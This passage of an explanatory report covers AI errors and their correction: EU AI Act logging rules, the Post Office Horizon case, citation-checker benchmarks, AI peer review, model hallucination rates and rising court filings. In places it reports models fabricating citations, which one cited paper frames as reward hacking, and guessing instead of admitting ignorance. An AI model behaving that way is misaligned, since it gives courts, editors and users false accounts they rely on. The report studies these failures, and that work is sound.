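The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on such records, but most of them do not apply yet. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include systems public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Ana's agency would be a deployer.

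| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps decide about them |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |
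| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected |

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

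Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If Ana's agency installed its system this year and left the design alone, it could wait until then. A bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system might never have to comply with these articles.

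The start dates for incident reports (Article 73) and explanations (Article 86) are less clear. The omnibus did not postpone either article, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives later dates, December 2027 and August 2028. These seem more workable, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, someone who asks for an explanation may be told that the right doesn't exist yet.

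#### What the logs would contain

Even when Article 12 applies, a log that complies with it may not be enough to reconstruct Ana's case. The article requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list specific contents for benefits systems. It does so only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include when someone used the system, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

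Technical standards could fill the gap. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management.

Six months is also short compared with the time it takes to discover errors. The two faults in Australia's payment cancellations went unnoticed for well over a year, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost much of the evidence of both. Six months is the minimum, and other laws may require longer.

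#### Incidents and explanations

The incident rules help preserve evidence by requiring a provider that investigates a serious incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One misread letter might not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the aims include detecting risks early and enabling quick action. But the reports go to authorities, and the article does not require the provider to tell the people harmed.

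Article 86 would help Ana more directly. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the deployer has the duty to answer and must rely on the provider's instructions for some of the information. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those an official makes based on the system's output. But an agency that didn't keep the output can give Ana only a general account of how its system is supposed to work.

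#### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

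The court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the firm could tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

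That kind of answer is easier to give for a credit score than for Ana's refusal. A firm with a fixed formula can enter a higher income and report the new score. With a language model, the agency would have to run each version of the letter many times, and the results would show how the model generally behaves. The agency needs the record to explain what it applied in Ana's case.

The right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, though the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. Ana's agency could reply that an official decided her case. To dispute this, she would need the record of what that official opened and changed.

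### Records the accused could not get

The British Post Office scandal involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting program, not AI. Fujitsu built Horizon, which recorded the takings of branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When it wrongly showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence.

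Until 2000, English law made prosecutors prove that a computer had been working properly before they could use a statement it had produced. Computer Weekly reported in *The Data Bill* and earlier coverage that the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, in 1995 that this duty was "somewhat onerous". Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

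A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. A subpostmaster could see that the figures were wrong but could not examine Fujitsu's software or its list of known errors. The Post Office, which was the accuser, was also the organisation best placed to get that evidence.

Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, and it became important evidence when 555 subpostmasters sued together. In December 2019 a judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with the system. The public inquiry later found that some senior people had known Horizon could make errors, and concluded that the Post Office had "maintained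 the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). In July 2026 the inquiry's chair wrote that the other five volumes of its report were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

Courts were still applying the presumption in March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish it. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have required a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. Lord Keen, a Conservative, supported the change and cited the growing use of AI. Probable Futures, a group of academics, had already argued that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

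A sensible argument for some presumption that computers work correctly is that trials would become slower and more expensive, usually for no benefit, if prosecutors had to call an expert to vouch for every till receipt and phone bill. A court could keep the presumption for evidence that nobody disputes and drop it when the defendant raises a specific doubt. The case for dropping it is stronger for AI, because a language model can work exactly as designed and still produce a false statement.

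### Privacy, cost and records nobody reads

Full audit records can cause harm. Ana's file contains medical details, and a store of a million such files would attract thieves. A log of every page an official opens can also be used to monitor staff. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so an agency can't keep everything forever in case it proves useful.

Separate storage, restricted access and a log of who looks at the files reduce these risks. The deletion date is harder to choose. It seems reasonable to keep the record for as long as the decision affects someone, plus the time they have to challenge it. Deleting the evidence while the refusal stands protects Ana's privacy but leaves her without the records she needs to get her allowance back. The agency could also send her a copy of the record with its decision. She would still have that copy after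 the agency deleted its own, though it wouldn't help find other people with the same problem.

If the records of each decision take up two megabytes, storing them for a million decisions costs around $500 a year at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Security, staff to answer requests and contracts that require suppliers to hand over their logs will cost far more, so a small organisation might reasonably keep full records only for decisions that could seriously hurt someone.

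The records are worth keeping even though nobody will read most of them, because an investigator can look up one case after a complaint or search all of them for a known fault. Anthropic's test records were of little interest until the company had a reason to search them, and its first search missed an incident.

A good record can help someone sue the organisation that keeps it. This gives organisations another reason to keep poor records, though they are less likely to mention it. Courts and tribunals could reverse this incentive. If Ana's agency can't show what its system produced or whether the official read the letter, the tribunal could assume that Ana is right on those points. Some agencies would then lose cases because of innocent gaps in their files. At present, the risk of losing because of missing records falls mostly on people like Ana, who don't control what the agency keeps.

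## Can automated checking find the errors that people miss?

Software can look up every citation in a brief or reread every file in an archive, which few people have time to do. In 2026 ICLR, a major AI conference, ran an automated reference checker on the papers it received and rejected those with confirmed fabrications. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of such tools by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, notes that ICLR also reported a significant rate of false alarms. The better checkers find most invented references, but nearly all references are genuine, so even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms.

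### How a citation checker works

A full check has four steps:

1. The program extracts a reference from the document and splits it into parts, such as the authors, title, year and page.
2. It searches one or more databases for a matching work.
3. It compares the details with the database's record.
4. It reads the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Many tools stop after the third step. Even those steps can go wrong, because the program may garble a title when it reads a PDF, or the database may not list a book that exists.

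An automated checker also needs a rule for how many wrong details make a reference fake. The checker in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives each match up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 counts as confirmed, so a real title with the right year and another paper's authors would pass. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts that reference as fabricated but not a real work with the wrong year. Kim and colleagues found that changing the definition changes which tool ranks first in their comparison.

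### Planted errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test all four steps. They took 1,000 excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions, most of them wrong. GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing its own searches and reading court opinions in up to 30 steps per excerpt.

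| Kind of error | How it looks | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The volume and page lead to no case | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | One case's name with another's citation | 100% |
| Wrong page reference | The right case but the wrong page | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented decision | A real case that does not support the claim | 83.2% |

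Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, a rate known as recall. Its precision was 40.8%, so about three in five of its alarms were false. Liu and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the flagged text contained the planted error or fell within it.

The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two numbers, which penalises a checker that finds errors by flagging almost everything. The penalty isn't very heavy here because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error. A program that flagged every citation would have recall of 100%, precision of about 25% and an F1 score of about 40%.

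Newer models have replaced GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer Opus 4.8 model. Claude Code had a higher F1 score than GPT-5, at 68.8%, because 76.1% of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 62.8% of all the errors. A law clerk with only an hour for checking might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer about to sign a brief might accept GPT-5's additional false alarms in order to miss fewer errors.

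The databases caused some of the failures. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers, which makes page references hard to check. Other failures occurred because the models ran out of steps, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

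The agent also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*. Lawyers had filed these briefs in federal appeals courts without anyone correcting the mistakes.

### Does the source support the claim?

Better databases would not fully solve the problem of wrong page references. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, several of them newer than GPT-5, and gave them the text of the cited page so they did not have to find it. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number changed, they detected 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it did not support the claim.

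The models may be slightly better than this suggests, because some altered pages could have supported the claim by chance. Legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

The models that raised fewer false alarms often missed more errors. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations but caught 36.5% of the wrong page numbers. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, caught 59.8% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. Telling the models specifically to check the cited page made them catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

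A checker can read the right page correctly and still approve bad advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An AI system says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. To catch the error, a checker would need to know who the parties were and look for exceptions beyond the cited sentence. This mistake only makes the person hurry, but someone told they have 60 days when the limit is 30 could lose the right to appeal.

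### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a publisher runs an automated checker on 100,000 references, of which 0.3% are fabricated, close to Zhao's estimate for biomedical papers. The checker catches 84% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine references.

- Of the 300 fabricated references, it flags 252 and misses 48.
- Of the 99,700 genuine references, it flags 1,994.

Only 252 of the publisher's 2,246 alarms, or 11%, are correct. The checker wrongly flags a small share of genuine references, but there are so many genuine references that most of its alarms are false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. People would have to sort the alarms by hand, and Xu's team took about a month to sort a similar number.

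Current tools flag far more than 2% of genuine references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
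| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change with a larger sample. But if the tools performed this way on the publisher's references, fewer than 1% of any tool's alarms would be real.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger test of 13 tools on 2,526 references. The tools wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the genuine references. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the best, found 91% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. The tool that wrongly flagged the fewest genuine references checked only whether each reference's digital identifier worked, and it found 22% of the false ones.

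Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of genuine references when it worked from memory and 43% when it could search databases. Models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. Models also had trouble with recent papers. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

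Some developers test their tools only on known fakes, which can't show how often the tools wrongly flag real references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), for example, reports a test on 100 confirmed fabrications and acknowledges that the test measures recall but not precision. In Kim's test, small open models flagged more than 95% of all references, so they would probably score very well on a test containing only fakes.

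#### Checking the alarms again

A second check can help a lot, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the publisher runs a second checker on the 2,246 alarms, and it confirms 84% of the real ones.

| | Fabricated references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 252 | 1,994 | 11% |
| Second check repeats 2% of the false alarms | 212 | 40 | 84% |
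| Second check repeats half of the false alarms | 212 | 997 | 18% |

The last row may be more realistic if both checkers use similar databases, because a book missing from one is often missing from the other. The second check also drops 40 fabrications that the first one caught, and it can't recover the 48 that the first one missed.

A second check works better if it searches differently from the first. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, database lookups agreed with human judgements on only 46% of a sample, so the researchers had an AI model with web access recheck the 31,980 citations the lookups had not confirmed.

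Kim's team used an AI model to check only the references that its own rule-based tool could not settle. The best combination of tool and model caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. The team treats this result as an upper bound on performance because it developed the tool alongside the test. Even with that performance, if 0.3% of references were fabricated, only about 7% of the flagged references would be fabricated.

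False alarms matter less if the writer runs the check before anyone else sees the document. The writer loses a few minutes, whereas a false accusation from an editor or judge can damage someone's reputation. AI systems can also check their own links before they answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a link-checking tool, and its share of broken links fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the links, often because websites block automated visits. A working link can also lead to a page that does not support the answer.

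### Fake references in the databases

A lookup is reliable only if the database lists only real works, but Google Scholar also creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. The increase has been steep since 2024 and appears in all four collections of papers they studied.

The estimate may be missing the most widely copied fake references. In the last stage of their search, the researchers accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. A fabricated reference could pass that test once several authors had copied it.

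A stricter checker could ignore these entries and require a publisher's record or the text of the work. But it would raise more false alarms about old books and small journals that have neither online.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that developers train new models on the same papers, so future models may learn today's fake references. Naser found that when at least three AI models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, because models seldom invent the same reference. Checking for such agreement could become less reliable if models learn the same fake references from published papers.

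### Mistakes in the research itself

AI systems can also look for mistakes in a paper's argument, calculations and use of sources. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term of an equation, and others were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

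The best of 12 systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Misused citations were the hardest errors to find, with best results of 47% in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11.9%.

Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, and it found 27% of the misused citations in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia's team, has to read the cited papers and found 47%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models had already learned that literature better.

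For most systems, fewer than 10% of the alarms on papers without planted errors were clearly false. This looks much better than the results for reference checkers, partly because the measures differ. Zubeldia and colleagues give the share of alarms that were false, while Kim and colleagues give the share of genuine references that a tool flagged. Real faults are also common in ordinary papers, while fabricated references are rare. Alarms about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models did most of the judging. A person checked the judgements about which planted errors the systems had found, but only for one paper.

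Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 natural errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. Google's tool, which splits a paper into parts and examines the difficult ones for longer, found 26. In one paper, it constructed a counterexample that disproved the main theorem. However, some of the published corrections may have been in the model's training data, which would make the test easier.

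Google also let authors use the tool before they submitted papers to two conferences. Of 733 authors who answered a survey at ICML, a machine learning conference, 35% said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results. At STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, 12% of 124 said the same. But only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can sort good comments from bad because they know their paper well, but an editor who used the tool on thousands of old papers would find that harder.

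Weaker models can be useless for finding errors in published articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles contained "clear errors", and they answered yes for most of them. A spot check found that some of the supposed errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

People and AI may also notice different mistakes. In a very small comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found one of the four errors that a human reader had found, and three that the reader had missed. If this holds more widely, an AI check would be more useful alongside a human reader than in place of one.

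### When a computer can check the whole claim

If someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check whether every step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps, without searching a database or judging what is plausible. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds as written. It would normally reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

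A rejected proof doesn't mean the theorem is false, because the program also rejects a sound argument with a missing step. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, because the program would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

Skepthical does something similar for parts of a paper, using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal and running code to recalculate numbers. An AI model first has to pick out the claim and translate it correctly, so the result is less certain than a formal proof. Lawyers have no comparable formal language for stating whether a 1974 opinion supports an argument about a school policy, and two good lawyers may disagree.

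### What software could have caught

A simple lookup would almost certainly have exposed the six invented opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*. It would also have caught *Marriage of Twigg* in the California dog dispute and the fake *Cousins* citation in Judge Wingate's corrected order.

The errors in the CorMedix ruling would have been harder to detect automatically, because the decisions that Judge Neals misdescribed were real. A checker that reads the opinions might well have flagged the errors, but someone would still have had to distinguish those flags from false alarms.

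A citation checker could not have caught the unlawful cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments, because finding the error required comparing the software with the amended law. A checker also cannot tell whether an insurer was right to refuse someone nursing care if the file leaves out the doctor's reasons. None of the benchmarks described here tests decisions like these.

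## Does correction keep pace as AI use grows?

A better checker reduces the number of uncorrected errors only if someone has time to correct what it finds. Even then, an institution can fall behind if AI helps people produce documents faster than reviewers can deal with the mistakes in them.

### A simple model of the backlog

For any month:

new errors = documents × error rate

corrections = errors found or correction capacity, whichever is smaller

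growth of the backlog = new errors − corrections

The error rate here is the share of documents that still contain an AI-caused error after their writers check them, counting one error per document. Capacity is the number of corrections staff can complete in a month.

Suppose people produce 100,000 documents a month with AI and 0.5% of them, or 500, contain an error. People notice 20% of these errors, or 100, but staff have time to correct only 80. The backlog of uncorrected errors then grows by 420 a month.

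Now suppose the number of documents triples while better AI halves the error rate. There are then 750 new errors a month. People notice 150 of them and staff still correct 80, so the backlog grows by 670 a month instead of 420. To keep new errors at 500, the error rate would have had to fall by two-thirds.

The model also shows which remedies would help after the tripling.

| Change | New errors | Found | Corrected | Added to backlog |
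|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 150 | 80 | 670 |
| People find every error | 750 | 750 | 80 | 670 |
| Staff can correct any number | 750 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| Both of these | 750 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Error rate falls to 0.05% | 150 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

Even perfect detection would not increase the number of corrections here if staff can correct only 80 errors, and even unlimited staff could correct only the 150 errors that people notice. Lowering the error rate helps even if the institution finds and corrects few errors.

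The backlog shrinks only when staff correct more errors in a month than people add. That can't happen if they deal only with the current month's errors, so someone also has to search older documents. Suppose there are 5,000 errors in the backlog and 500 new ones, and a search finds 20% of all 5,500. If staff can correct 600 of the 1,100 errors found, the backlog falls by 100. If they can correct only 400, it grows by 100, and finding more errors wouldn't change that.

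Even with unlimited staff, this backlog would settle at 2,000 errors. Each month, people would add 500 errors to those 2,000, and the search would find 500 of the resulting 2,500.

### Are newer models making fewer errors?

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users, on 92 requests for legal documents. They based the requests on filings that had got people into trouble in court, and counted a citation as fabricated if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name.

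The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test didn't count real cases that the models misdescribed, so the full error rates were higher.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, so these percentages don't show how often chatbots invent cases today. They are also rates per citation, while a judge deals with whole documents, and the later models put more citations in each one. A model that writes ten citations per document and invents 5% of them produces an average of 0.5 fake citations per document. A more accurate model that writes 20 and invents 3% produces 0.6.

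The most useful figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that asks them hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which the model guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The October figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

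| Model | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and guessed on 4% of the rest, so about 2% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's score implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. An office that switched from Claude to Argon would get far fewer false answers, but staff would have to look up many more facts themselves.

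The newer model guesses more in both families. OpenAI's guess rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, while the share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points. Developers have some reason to accept more guessing in return for more correct answers, because the overall index of model ability from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives correct answers twice as much weight as avoiding guesses. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about benchmarks in general.

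Over a longer period, models have improved. When the test began in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best model scored 13, which is roughly its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 in October 2026. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis had by then dropped questions that had become too easy, added others and corrected faulty ones.

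The questions are also deliberately hard, so the models should make fewer mistakes in routine work. The number of those mistakes that end up in a filing or a paper still depends on whether the user checks.

### Is the number of documents growing?

Better AI may make fewer errors per document, but it could also make drafting so much easier that the total number of errors rises. Liu and colleagues cite a legal scholar who compares this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it.

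*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models how AI could bring more cases to court. In the model, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up. Suppose the claim is worth $10,000 and the person has a 20% chance of winning alone, so suing alone is worth $2,000 on average. If preparing the documents takes effort worth $3,000, the person gives up. If AI cuts that to $1,000, the person sues, which adds a case. AI also leads some people who would have hired a lawyer to sue alone, which changes who writes the documents but not the number of cases.

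#### American courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared civil cases filed in US federal courts before and after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoners' petitions. Cases brought by people without lawyers rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while all civil cases rose only 3%. People without lawyers account for most of the recorded AI incidents in court, so errors could increase even if the total number of cases barely changes.

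Each of these cases also seems to involve more paperwork. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted docket entries, which are the motions, orders and other items a court records in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Cases with lawyers were producing 23% more each, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

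AI may not be the main cause of the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing. People who fall behind on their debts can rarely afford a lawyer. The response also notes that federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left more people to sue on their own.

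Zhang and colleagues tried to separate AI from other causes by using prisoners' petitions as a comparison. Across 89 federal districts, the share of cases involving people without lawyers rose 6.6 percentage points more in other civil cases than in prisoners' petitions. The gap was still 5.7 points after they allowed for the earlier trend. A change that affected every filer in a district, such as a change in how the court handles documents, is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. But the comparison can't rule out Georgetown Law's explanation, credit card debt and weaker consumer protection, because these mostly affect people outside prison.

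Shah and Levy provide more direct evidence that people use AI for these documents. They ran 1,600 complaints, which begin lawsuits, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested this one on legal documents. However, the software flagged only one of the 800 complaints written before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably don't explain the rise.

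A judge has to read the extra paperwork regardless of what caused it. The cause matters more for the error rate, because a filing by someone who couldn't afford a lawyer and didn't use AI can't contain an AI-caused error.

#### Employment tribunals

Employment claims in Britain rose by 39% in a year, and unresolved individual claims rose by 55%, to 64,000 in March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that about 70,000 were open by the end of June. Judges blame AI for part of the growth but describe their evidence as anecdotal.

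The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which settles employment disputes, has grown by more than 70% in three years, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

These are backlogs of undecided cases, most of which may contain no AI-caused error. They matter here because the people who must decide the cases would also have to notice and correct errors.

#### Scientific papers

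In science, Zhao and colleagues found that authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had increased their output faster than similar authors whose papers did not. The first group published much less before 2023 but had largely caught up by 2025. Its output had grown about twice as much as the other group's on arXiv and about three times as much on SSRN.

If careless authors increase their output faster than careful ones, the average error rate can rise even if no author becomes more careless. Suppose careful authors write 900 papers, 1% of which contain a fake reference, and careless authors write 100, 10% of which do. Then 19 of the 1,000 papers contain a fake reference, or 1.9%. If the careless authors triple their output and the careful authors' output stays the same, 39 of 1,200 papers do, or 3.3%.

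### Who has time to make the corrections?

Shah and Levy begin with the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after AI-written stories pushed the total to about five times the usual level. Federal courts can't stop accepting cases the way a magazine can stop taking submissions, nor can they add permanent judges the way it can hire editors. Only Congress can increase the number of permanent federal judges, and that number has grown modestly for decades.

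Judges already complain that fake citations take up their time. A judge in Laredo, Texas, whose federal court is one of the country's busiest, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government. A judge in New York found five nonexistent cases in a motion about a routine procedural question, and then had to research the law on lawyers' misconduct instead of deciding the motion.

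More filings can therefore add errors and also reduce the number a court is able to correct. If the tripled workload in the example left staff time for only 40 corrections instead of 80, the backlog would grow by 710 a month.

The Fair Work Commission has responded by trying to handle each case faster. It shortened its settlement conferences because of heavy caseloads and limited funding (So, 2026, *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*). Its president attributed some of the extra work to AI-generated claims by people without lawyers. In October it also moved unfair dismissal claims online (McNamara, 2026, *AI, admin, and accessibility*). Online forms may save staff time without any loss of care, but shorter conferences leave less time to discover that something in a claim is untrue.

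Journals don't seem to publish how many staff they have for correcting papers, but earlier research gives some idea of the workload. Xu's research assistants each confirmed about 46 invalid references in roughly a month. At that pace, about 176 people would have to work continuously just to confirm the 8,140 hallucinated references a month that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, assuming that software flagged them all. More precise software would reduce this checking, but editors would still have to write to each paper's authors and decide what to do about the paper.

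Health insurers also don't report how many appeals each reviewer decides, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had less time per appeal when Medicare Advantage appeals increased in 2024.

The main public count of court cases involving AI errors depends largely on one person's time. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to his database in September 2025 and five or six by December, when he told Bloomberg Government that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". If he fell behind, the count would grow more slowly even if errors kept increasing at the same rate.

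### What share of errors gets corrected?

| Institution | Measured | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Courts: filings | No share measured | How many fake citations anyone notices |
| Courts: rulings | No share measured | How many rulings with fakes remain in force |
| arXiv | Moderation stops about 21% of nonexistent references before posting | Share corrected after posting |
| Journals, before publication | About 15% of hallucinated references in preprints are gone from the published version | Whether reviewers or authors removed them |
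| Journals, after publication | 1.6% of 2,810 papers with known fakes had any notice | Share corrected among papers on nobody's list |
| Medicare Advantage insurers | Appeals reversed 9.3% of denials in 2024 | Share of wrong denials reversed |
| Australian payment cancellations, first fault (a rule-based system, not AI) | 604 of 964 people had received compensation by December 2025 | Cancellations caused by faults not yet found |
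| Companies: driverless cars | Waymo updated every recalled car in two recalls | Whether the updates cured the faults |
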